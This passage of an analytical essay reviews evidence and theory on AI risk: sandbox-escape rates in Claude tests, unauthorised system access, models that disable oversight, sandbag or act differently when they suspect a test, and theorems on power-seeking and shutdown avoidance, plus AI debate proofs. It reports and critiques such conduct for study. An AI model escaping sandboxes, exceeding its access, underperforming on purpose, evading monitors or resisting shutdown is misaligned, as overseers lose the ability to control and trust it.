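The experiment on public transport also has a mundane explanation. Researchers told the models that nothing mattered except their goal, so the models may have disabled the oversight mechanism in obedience to a badly worded order. Repeating the experiment with milder wording would help test this explanation. The experiment on deliberate underperformance included such a comparison, which makes it more convincing. A transcript proves that a model produced certain words or actions, but researchers need controls before they can call this scheming. Summerfield and colleagues conclude that the work they reviewed was too weak to support strong claims either way, and say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

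### Measured rates

A rate is more informative than a demonstration if it is clear what the rate measures. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic runs on its Claude models. An AI agent gets a routine task inside a sandbox, an environment meant to limit which files and networks it can reach. The testers have deliberately weakened the sandbox and left something outside it that would help with the task.

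Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of these scenarios, but then misbehaved far less often than earlier models did. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it also reported that the model was less likely to escape sandboxes in controlled tests (Kovacs 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). A single escape shows that escapes are possible, however rare they are, but a large fall in the rate matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to use a model.

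The rate depends on what the testers count, since a model can reach outside the sandbox without misusing what it finds. It also depends on the setting. Models reached outside up to 96% less often with simple precautions, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to them. The testers designed the scenarios to be tempting, so a fifth to a third is not an estimate of how often the models would do this in everyday work.

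Even records of real incidents can give very different rates. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company found three of them among about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, or one in 47,000. A later search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found only four, or one in 120 million. The rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500, mainly because most transcripts in the larger search gave a model little or no opportunity to gain such access. The rate depends on which transcripts are counted, just as an argument about possible goals depends on what is counted, but here people can at least inspect the cases.

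A low rate is also less reassuring if the model is good at concealment. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 states that monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception, but it also ranks the model among the most capable the company had tested at completing covert side tasks. The model may have the capability without the propensity, but monitors are also more likely to miss deception by a model with that capability.

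### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently when it treats a situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines what Anthropic disclosed about this for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model's internal activity indicated that it treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5, an earlier model, was 32%. A model's writing reveals less than its internal activity about what influenced its choices. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which models changed their answers because of a hint, but mentioned the hint in their written reasoning only 20% to 30% of the time.

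Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let s be the share of scenarios in which a model suspects a test, a its rate of misbehaviour in those scenarios, and b its rate in the others. The measured rate is then

r = s × a + (1 − s) × b.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of test scenarios, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 43% of the scenarios, its rate of misbehaviour in the rest is 3%/0.57, or about 5.3%, which is still low. If it suspects a test in 95% of them, the rate in the rest is 3%/0.05, or 60%. A measured rate of 3% is compatible with both. Only the 43% figure comes from a real audit, though, and perfect behaviour under suspicion is an extreme assumption.

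The effect could also go the other way, with tests overstating the danger, because a model that believes its targets are imaginary may attack them more readily than real ones. In all four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) had already listed among its limitations that models might suspect tests more often than the company believed.

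## Coherence theorems and expected-utility agents

The counting arguments concern which goals an AI is likely to have. According to another argument, which is meant to apply whatever the goals are, any sufficiently capable AI will act as if it were maximising expected utility, because others could exploit an agent that did anything else. Many discussions of risk start by assuming an AI of this kind, which pursues one fixed measure of success as far as it can, so a proof that capable AIs will be like this would matter a great deal.

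Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, cited such a proof, the expected utility theorem. He said it shows that "any agent must behave as if it maximizes the expected utility" of some utility function, or else be open to exploitation, losing resources without gaining anything it values. He argued that competition and natural selection push agents to fix only the weaknesses that others are already exploiting. An AI able to rewrite itself would look for every weakness and remove those it could fix without using too many resources, and so would come close to being a perfectly rational economic agent. Omohundro predicted that even a chess-playing robot would then resist attempts to switch it off.

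Yudkowsky developed the argument in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which appeals to a family of "coherence theorems". One example is a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who wants only to save as many lives as possible. Suppose the administrator spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one life, and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three. Buying the machine instead would save two more lives and leave $900,000. To avoid all such mistakes, the administrator must act as though each life had the same price. This is right, apart from complications when a purchase is large compared with the budget. But the administrator already has a goal, so the example only shows how to pursue one well.

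### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. Expected utility replaces the money with numbers that represent how much the agent wants each outcome.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s when such numbers exist. Their theorem is about an agent that chooses between prospects, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. Here A ≻ B means that the agent prefers A to B, A ≽ B means that it either prefers A or is indifferent, and pA + (1 − p)C is a prospect that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, a paper for the journal *Philosophical Studies*, uses these four axioms:

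| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both) |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Continuity | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C for some p and q strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Independence | If A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1 |

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U, which gives each outcome x a number, such that

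A ≽ B exactly when Σ p(x)U(x) ≥ Σ q(x)U(x),

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of x under A and B. The numbers have no natural zero or unit, so doubling them all or adding ten to each makes no difference.

The theorem therefore describes agents whose preferences already meet the axioms. It contains nothing about exploitation or intelligence, and does not imply that an agent that violates an axiom would come to satisfy it. Applying the theorem to future AI requires a separate argument that a capable agent will satisfy each axiom. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. Omohundro's version, in which they are the agent's own degrees of belief, requires another theorem with additional axioms.

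### Money pumps

The usual argument is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that is certain to leave it worse off. To adapt an example from Bales, suppose an agent has an apple and 100 pence. It prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny for any swap it prefers. A trader sells it the banana, then the carrot, then the original apple, which leaves it with 97 pence. After 100 trades it has a banana and no money. These preferences violate transitivity, and no utility function fits them, because it would need U(apple) > U(carrot) > U(banana) > U(apple).

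This pump works on an agent that considers each offer by itself. An agent that remembered the earlier trades could keep its circular preferences and refuse to repeat the cycle. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps for agents that look ahead, but these need extra assumptions about how such agents plan.

Arbital gives a money pump against agents who violate the independence axiom, based on an experiment by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that a coin toss beforehand decides whether one gets to play. If U($0) = 0, the first preference requires U($1m) > 0.9 × U($5m), and the second requires the reverse inequality.

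Suppose a switch is set to the $1 million option, and a coin toss will decide whether the person plays. Before the toss, the person pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the toss lets the person play, they now prefer the certain million and pay another penny to move the switch back. If it doesn't, they get nothing and have still spent a penny. In both cases, they would have been better off leaving the switch alone.

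As Bales points out, nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid any risk of some terrible outcome, whether that risk is 10%, 0.01% or smaller still. This may be unwise, but the penny always buys some reduction in risk, so the agent isn't certain to lose. Bales imagines an AI that treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. Such an AI would violate continuity but might not be easy to cheat. If a stranger promised to prevent infinite suffering for £100, the AI would consider whether the stranger was lying and whether the money could do more good elsewhere.

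The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that the argument also fails for completeness. An agent violates completeness when it neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. For example, someone who can't compare two jobs may still have no preference when one of them comes with an extra £1, whereas someone indifferent between the jobs would choose the one with the extra £1.

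Suppose an agent prefers A to A⁻, which is A minus a penny, but can't compare either one with B. If it starts with A, it might swap A for B and then B for A⁻, losing a penny for nothing. It can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up A, it refuses A⁻, so it avoids the loss and keeps its incomplete preferences.

Bales suspects that the money pump against completeness still succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves. This is partly right. An agent that swaps A for B and then refuses A⁻ acts like one that values B at least as much as A. But if it starts with B, it may accept A⁻, as if it valued A⁻ at least as much as B. A utility function over the three options can fit either run but not both, and the agent ends neither run with an option it likes less than the one it started with. So even if an observer can correctly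 model each run as utility maximisation, it may be wrong to infer that a single fixed ranking lies behind them all.

### A theorem cited for more than it states

Thornley objected more broadly to how people cite these results. For about fifteen years, writers on AI safety had claimed that certain theorems prove an agent must be representable as maximising expected utility or be liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that some other available strategy is sure to match or beat. Thornley replied that no such theorems exist. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem isn't one, since it doesn't involve dominated strategies.

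Arbital's essay calls Abraham Wald's complete class theorem the real argument for expected utility. Roughly, the theorem shows that every decision rule is either dominated or the best rule for some assignment of probabilities. The theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it takes as given a number for how bad each result would be, so it assumes much of what a utility function was supposed to explain.

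The essay is fairly careful. A note describes its demonstrations as "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", which makes them informal conjectures. The title has no such qualification, and a reader who remembers only the title will probably remember a theorem. In Omohundro's sentence, a small slip turns a result of the form "if an agent's preferences meet the axioms, a utility function represents them" into a statement about what any agent must do.

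People can catch this kind of mistake without following a proof, by checking in the theorem's exact wording whether the claim is a conclusion or an assumption. Here, meeting the axioms is an assumption, and the money-pump arguments meant to justify it rely on further premises.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) gives a narrower theorem for a world without chance, where the current state and the agent's action fix the next state, and the agent cares only about the state at some final time. The theorem does rule out some behaviour. Suppose an agent could finish at either X or Y from each of two starting points. If it goes to X from one and Y from the other, it can't be maximising any utility function that values X and Y differently. But critics of the argument doubt that mathematics can establish that an AI cares only about the final state, as the theorem assumes.

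### Every behaviour maximises something

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, showed what happens without that assumption. Take any agent at all, and define a utility function over histories and actions by

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent's actual behaviour scores 1 at every step, and any other behaviour scores less. The agent is therefore a perfect utility maximiser, even if it is a robot that only twitches. The fruit trader can be one too. As Bales observes, it may value a banana at the first trade more than an apple then, a carrot at the second more than a banana then, and an apple at the third more than a carrot then. On that description, its preferences aren't circular, and it got what it wanted each time.

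So we can't predict anything about an AI's behaviour from the fact that it will act as if maximising expected utility, unless we also limit what its utility function can depend on. Shah in effect argues that if being representable as a utility maximiser were enough to make an AI dangerous, the twitching robot would be dangerous too. The argument for danger therefore needs an additional premise, that the AI has goals in the ordinary sense. Omohundro included this premise from the start by defining an intelligent system as one that acts in the world to accomplish some goal.

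None of this shows that AI will be safe. Shah agrees that nobody would build a superintelligent machine that only twitched, but points out that this is an empirical fact about what people build and doesn't follow from the theorems.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument "technically sound" but objects that it misses an important link between coherence and goals. Simplicity might be that link. A utility function for the twitching robot has to list every twitch, so it is no shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. For a chess program, the goal "win the game" is very short and predicts many of the moves. If capable AIs have simple utility functions, as Bales thinks one could argue, calling them utility maximisers would be informative. But researchers would have to study AI systems to support that hypothesis.

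### Pressure towards coherence

The best defence of the argument is that it describes a pressure on agents, even if it doesn't show how they must behave. Grace (2021) made this reply to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. An agent that wants several things, and notices that it is giving up resources only to end up where it started, has a reason by its own standards to change. Nobody has shown how strong this pressure is, and it may not exist for a system with hardly any goals.

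Training could create a similar pressure from outside. If developers grade an AI on the results it achieves, a system that wastes time on circular trades will get lower grades, so training will tend to remove that behavior. It will also tend to remove any preference for circular trades for their own sake, so Shah's artificial utility functions are unlikely to describe a system trained this way. This is a good reply that doesn't depend on a theorem, but it assumes that developers grade results, as they often do, and it supports coherence mainly in situations that resemble training. A system can also avoid circular trades without having a long-term goal. For example, a system that answers each question as well as it can, and has no aims beyond the current answer, never makes circular trades.

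Bales doubts that even strong pressure would make an AI fully coherent. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Boards still use majority voting, presumably because few people are in a position to exploit these circular preferences. Psychologists have also observed that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. More intelligent agents may have more complicated preferences, which are harder to keep consistent. Bales rightly treats these examples as only suggestive, since boards and animals are not much like an AI that engineers are deliberately making more capable.

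Coherence also protects an agent less than one might expect, because fraudsters rarely use circular trades when they can lie, and an agent with perfectly consistent preferences can still believe a lie. Removing inconsistencies also takes effort that could go into something else, such as understanding the stock market. Van Rooij and others argued in 2018 that even acting as if one maximised expected utility is computationally intractable. Bales answers that an AI could approximate expected-utility maximisation or describe the world in less detail, but either would mean giving something up.

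An AI with incoherent preferences might not want a coherent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and could design a successor that consistently ranks A above C. That successor would pay to exchange C for A. The designer prefers C to A, so it would regard this as paying for a worse outcome.

Bales therefore rejects the original argument but draws the weaker conclusion that the risk of exploitation probably pushes AI systems closer to expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations they meet often and where exploitation is a serious danger. How worrying this is depends on what the utility function covers. An AI that values winning chess games at any time and place has a reason to survive and gather resources, while one that values winning only the current game has much less reason. The theorems about power-seeking assume agents that already choose optimally, so they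 can't show whether training will produce the first kind of AI or the second.

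## Theorems about power-seeking

Omohundro's prediction that a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off is one case of the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things help with almost any goal, so we should expect agents with very different final goals to pursue them. Bostrom's list included survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, a web page that accompanies a recent book on superintelligence, compares them to fuel, which nearly all drivers need whatever their destination.

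Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, called the existing arguments "primarily philosophical" and offered a mathematical model. The model divides the universe into regions, and an agent moves resources between them to maximize total value. An agent that doesn't care what happens in a region will drain it if the resources are more useful elsewhere. This is true, but applying it to humanity requires assuming that the AI cares little about the region where people live.

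Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, wanted a more general result and announced in 2019 that seeking power was "provably" instrumentally convergent in simple models of step-by-step choice. Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that the theorem didn't support this claim, because one of its key relationships was partly circular. Turner accepted the correction in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, but wrote that there was "a pretty good chance" that the theorem they were looking for existed "in full generality". That theorem would show that, from any given starting point, agents tend to seek states that give them more control over the future. The conjecture was informal, with "tend" and "control" still to be defined exactly, and Turner added that it might be false.

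### Power as average attainable value

The definitions come from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021). It models the world as a Markov decision process, which has finitely many states and in which the agent's action determines the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function R gives each state a number. A policy specifies an action for every state. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible, with a reward t steps in the future multiplied by γᵗ for some γ between 0 and 1.

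The power of a state is how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from state s, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can't influence. The fraction in front converts the total into an average reward per step.

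Suppose an agent can either shut down or carry on and choose between two end states, A and B. It stays forever in whichever of the three states it reaches, and their rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent receives the same reward r at every step, so its power is the average of r, which is 1/2. If it carries on, it can choose the larger of two rewards, which is 2/3 on average, so carrying on gives it more power.

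Avoiding shutdown is also more often the best choice. For an agent that cares about the long run, only the end state matters. The three rewards have the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest, and shutdown is best one time in three.

Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on a particular probability distribution, so they defined "most" by counting permutations. Take any reward function, for example one that gives rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three end states. There are six ways to assign those numbers. Two of them give the 10 to shutdown and four give it to A or B. An option is at least as good for "most" reward functions if, whatever numbers one starts with, at least as many of the rearrangements favour it as favour the alternative. (By this definition an exact tie also counts, though the paper gives conditions that rule ties out as a general result.)

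The main theorems require a symmetry in the environment. Roughly, the futures open to the agent after one action must include a relabelled copy of the futures open to it after another. Swapping the labels then turns every reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger set, and no two functions turn into the same one. The functions that favour the smaller set therefore can't be in the majority. In Pac-Man, for instance, walking into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while other directions leave thousands of possible end states open. Most reward functions favour staying alive, though few resemble the game's actual score.

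This is narrower than the theorem Turner had hoped for. In the 2019 post, Turner described someone who can go to college and then enter one of two careers, or go to trade school, which leads to a third career but leaves college open afterwards. If the rewards of the careers are independent and uniform, trade school has a power of 3/4, because all three careers remain open, and college has a power of 2/3. But two times in three, the best career is one that requires college, and going to trade school first only delays it. An appendix to the paper proves, in an environment with the same structure, that actions which tend to bring more power do not always tend to be optimal. So the strongest version of the conjecture is false, and the weaker versions that Turner and colleagues proved depend on the structure of the environment.

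"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" acknowledges the limits of its theorems. They cover optimal policies in fully observable worlds with finitely many states, while most real tasks are only partly observable and trained systems are rarely optimal. The paper also notes that its method counts every permutation of a reward function equally, although designers try to choose good reward functions. Its argument for danger relies on a conjecture in the discussion section that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents.

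### Dreamland

The philosopher David Thorstad has written the most detailed criticism of these theorems. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he replaces the environment's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Each state consists of some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

In the small example, if Dreamland has k states, there are k + 2 possible end states, each equally likely to have the highest reward. Dreamland is therefore best with probability k/(k + 2). This is one in three with the original single state and 80% with eight states. With 98 states it is 98%, so by the reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown, almost every agent should choose Dreamland.

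Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, developers could remove the threat by telling them about it. If a sophisticated agent would instead notice that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them alike, then the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour, and the original argument about shutdown also relied on the number of states.

The second answer is surely right. An agent that gives every Dreamland state the same reward prefers Dreamland one time in three, however large k is. The 98% figure came from treating the rewards as independent, which means that the agent's goal distinguishes two ways of counting sheep as sharply as it distinguishes counting sheep from anything else. Under the same assumption, each of Pac-Man's thousands of end states counts separately. A defender can plausibly reply that there are far more things for a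 goal to be about in the outside world than in a sheep-counting program. But that is a claim about what AI systems will care about, and the theorem was supposed to work without such a claim.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad also separates three claims that people often conflate. The weakest is that certain things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would therefore be likely to pursue those things. The strongest is that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Only the strongest claim is enough for the argument that power-seeking AI threatens human existence.

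Neither step follows automatically. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Many people want more money or influence without wanting to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a country may seek power without destroying every competitor if it places even modest value on the people who live elsewhere.

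The first of Thorstad's three charges against Turner and colleagues is "premise shifting", or proving something other than what the argument needs. Their theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. They define "power" as the ability to achieve one's goals, which an agent could want more of in order to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) adds that an agent which regards shutdown as the best outcome could seek power by shutting itself down. The definition allows this because, if one averages only over reward functions that reward shutdown alone, shutdown has the greatest power of any state.

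The criticism is fair, but resistance to shutdown would matter even in an AI that wasn't trying to rule anyone, because being able to switch a system off protects people against many other faults. Thorstad agrees that this point has a place in the wider argument.

The second charge, "threat durability", is that a simple technical fix might remove the danger, as Dreamland seems to. The third, "motivational inertness", is the most important. An agent acts on the values it has, and rearrangements of those values don't affect what it does. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a set of values that favours robbery, and adding blackmail and murder to the list produces many more sets that favour crime. But the number of crimes available doesn't make Thorstad more likely to commit one. The number of rearrangements would matter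 only if an agent could easily have ended up with the rearranged values, and the model doesn't include the training that determines which values an agent gets.

This is the missing bridging premise, and the counting arguments for scheming have the same gap. Thorstad argues for the opposite premise, citing evidence that language models understand morality well. Asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, GPT-4o rejected the idea of giving everyone tumours to speed up research. But what a model writes about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what it would do, and under the orthogonality thesis a machine can understand morality without caring about it. Thorstad also observes, correctly, that no known case of a system learning the wrong goal comes close to the scale the argument requires, but systems too weak to disempower anyone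 couldn't have provided such a case.

The 2024 paper also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI. Anyone judging how dangerous AI systems will be has to consider the choices designers are likely to make. Otherwise, the theorems show at most that designers should exercise some judgement.

### What follows from random goals

One might still ask what an agent would do if nobody knew anything about its goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, studied agents whose desires are chosen at random and found that they are biased towards only a few kinds of choice. They tend to leave less to chance, to preserve their present desires and to keep their options open. Gallow did not find better than even odds that such an agent would choose to promote its own survival, improve its intelligence or acquire resources. (Even the preservation of desires is in dispute.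 *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.)

A bias towards keeping options open may not lead to everything else on Bostrom's list. Gallow doubts that it would favour removing humans from power, the case that matters most, because doing so might leave the agent with fewer others to interact with and so fewer options. One critic replied that Gallow's models contain no actions like those on the list, and that instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position to pursue one's goals later.

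Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds that idea partly right. The paper considers an expected-utility maximiser facing a tree of choices and chance events that leads to one of finitely many outcomes. The agent's utility function is random, with no bias towards any outcome. The agent gains power when it can bring about a larger set of probability distributions over outcomes. If one branch of the tree offers everything that another does and something more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, as it might for an agent that gained an all-purpose resource such as money, the agent is practically certain to choose the branch with the larger set, and would accept some risk to reach it.

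These results are almost true by definition, and Tarsney admits that real choices will rarely fit them, because most options close off some possibilities and open others. A fifth result shows that no definition of power can solve this problem completely. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8.3% each. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is happy with the rest prefers the first option, because it guarantees a good result and the second gives only about a 92% chance of one. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent to the rest prefers the second, because it gives a 25% chance of that outcome instead of one in nine. So without knowing something about the agent's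 goals, nobody can say which option gives "more power" in a sense that predicts behaviour.

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, is an important exception. It is at least as good as any other position for every expected-utility maximiser, and power close to it is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence could be a useful guide to an AI with a good chance of taking control of everything, but a poor guide to one with many rivals of comparable strength. Both conclusions assume expected-utility maximisation, whose justification Tarsney also doubts, and roughly random goals. Tarsney offers no argument that real AI systems will have such goals.

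Carlsmith reached a similar position after criticism of his 2021 report, which argued for existential risk from power-seeking AI. He conceded that its discussion of instrumental convergence was among its weakest parts. Whether an agent seeks power depends on its abilities and circumstances as well as its goals. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Carlsmith sees no very clean argument that systems would seek power dangerously if they couldn't take over easily, only a list of difficulties that become more worrying as takeover gets easier. For systems that could take over very easily and in many ways, he thinks something closer to the classic argument applies. This answers the objection that people seldom seek world domination, since they seldom have the chance. It also makes the argument depend much less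 on the theorems and more on how easy takeover will be, which is an empirical question.

### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that agents choose optimally. They found that the tendency to seek power depends on retargetability, which is whether changing some setting can redirect the agent from one kind of outcome to another. The setting might be a utility function, or the reward function that developers use in training.

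Let A be the set of outcomes in which Pac-Man dies at once, and B the set in which it survives. A decision procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if every setting that leads to A can be rearranged in n ways that lead to B, and no two of these rearrangements ever produce the same setting. Each setting that leads to A then has n settings of its own that lead to B, so at least n times as many rearrangements lead to B as to A. With one way to die and two fruits to reach, n is 2. A procedure can be retargetable whether it maximises utility, picks an outcome at random, or just follows a dial with six positions, only one of which leads to death, but not if it always chooses death.

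Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the idea with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game about exploring a temple full of traps. An early learning algorithm, DQN, never got out of the first room, so no change of reward could direct it to anything outside. A later method, Go-Explore, explores well enough that changing the rewards for treasures can send it to different rooms. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable. If so, agents too weak to seek power today might start to do so as training improves. This would explain why weak systems have not already behaved in the way the theorem suggests, but it would also make the prediction harder to test in advance.

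The theorem is more general than the earlier one, but the result depends on what one rearranges. In the game's first position the player has five possible actions. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If one rearranges rewards over the five actions, the reward settings that favour some other action outnumber those that favour climbing down by at least four to one, so most settings lead to death. If one rearranges rewards over the situations the player could eventually reach, most settings favour staying alive and hence climbing down. Turner and Tadepalli point out this difference, and they regard systems that can be redirected only between actions as less worrying but also less useful.

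Dropping the assumption of optimality also doesn't answer the charge of motivational inertness. Most positions of a steering wheel would take a car off the road, but drivers don't choose a position at random. Similarly, if developers can aim a training process at many outcomes, they might aim it at a good one. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results don't prove that anyone will build a dangerous AI, and the first exception they list is an AI aligned with human interests.

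In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to account for training. They assumed that a trained agent ends up with some goal consistent with the rewards it received, and showed that, under simplifying assumptions, it is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces the choice in a new situation. This result is more relevant to real systems because it excludes goals that training would have eliminated, but it still needs an assumption about which of the remaining goals training favours. Thorstad objects that the result, like the others, is about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, not about seeking power over people.

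### Turner's second thoughts

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had challenged the whole approach early on, in an exchange with Turner on an online forum. Ngo's main objection was that it was misguided to think about optimal policies. An optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and need infinite computing power, so it is more like a cheat sheet than a skill. Ngo also argued that instrumental convergence concerns the goals an agent has learned, which may be distributed very differently from reward functions. For example, neural networks might easily learn rules of conduct but rarely learn to plan towards distant outcomes.

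Turner replied at the time that simplified models are a reasonable place to start, as when a physicist treats a cow as a sphere and then adds the details that matter. Ngo answered that some simplifications describe a different phenomenon, and that studying them can worsen people's understanding of the real one.

Turner later came to agree with Ngo. In a comment added to the exchange, Turner wrote that failing to listen to Ngo on this point had been "a serious error" and had made the work much less influential than it could have been. Turner has also criticised the first paper for treating reward as what a trained agent aims at. In training, reward is a signal that changes the network, and as Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge in a footnote, a network shaped by reward need not pursue it. None of this affects the proofs, and Turner still thinks they show something interesting about agents that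 plan using goals they represent internally. Turner's change of mind about the bridging premise is unusually good evidence against it, because Turner had strong reasons to want the theorems to matter.

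## Debate between AI systems and its complexity-theory proofs

Theorems can also support a plan for making AI safe. As AI systems take on harder work, people will struggle to judge whether it was done well, a problem that researchers call scalable oversight. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems should argue over the answer to a question while a person judges which of them gave the most useful true information. They supported this with a theorem that if both systems argue as well as possible, a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class of problems. Real debates are very different from the one in the theorem, but in this case the gap has led researchers to prove better theorems.

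In the proposed game, both systems state an answer and then take turns making short statements. Developers would train the systems on many such games, much as AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. One system wins exactly when the other loses, so training rewards each for exposing the other's errors. Proponents hope that telling the truth becomes the winning strategy.

### What the theorem proves

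PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, however long it takes. Every problem in NP is in PSPACE, because a computer can try the possible solutions one at a time and reuse the same memory. Counting the prime numbers up to 2ⁿ is also in PSPACE. There are too many numbers to check quickly, but a computer can work through them while storing only the current number and a running total.

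An efficient judge working alone can solve only problems that have efficient methods. If an AI system proposes a solution and the judge checks it, the two can solve problems in NP. Adding an opponent who can reply extends the range of problems, which reaches all of PSPACE if the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the input's length. Irving and colleagues' proof is only a few lines long because a textbook theorem already describes every PSPACE problem as a game between two players with an efficient referee.

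For example, suppose two systems, Alice and Bob, are debating how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The answer is six, but Alice claims seven. She must split the range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this until they reach a single number.

| Disputed claim | Alice's split | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 has 7 primes | 1–8 has 4, 9–16 has 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
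| 9–16 has 3 primes | 9–12 has 1, 13–16 has 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 has 2 primes | 13–14 has 1, 15–16 has 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 has 1 prime | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up to the disputed total, and that 15 is not prime. Alice could have put the error elsewhere but could not have avoided it, because two correct counts never add up to a wrong total. So every false claim has at least one false claim directly below it, and Bob can follow these down to a single number. If Alice had given correct counts throughout, every path would have ended in a true claim and Bob could not have won. One path chosen by a strong opponent is therefore enough to show whether the original count is correct. For the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, the path has 100 steps, while the tree has about 10³⁰ numbers at the bottom.

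### From the theorem to real debates

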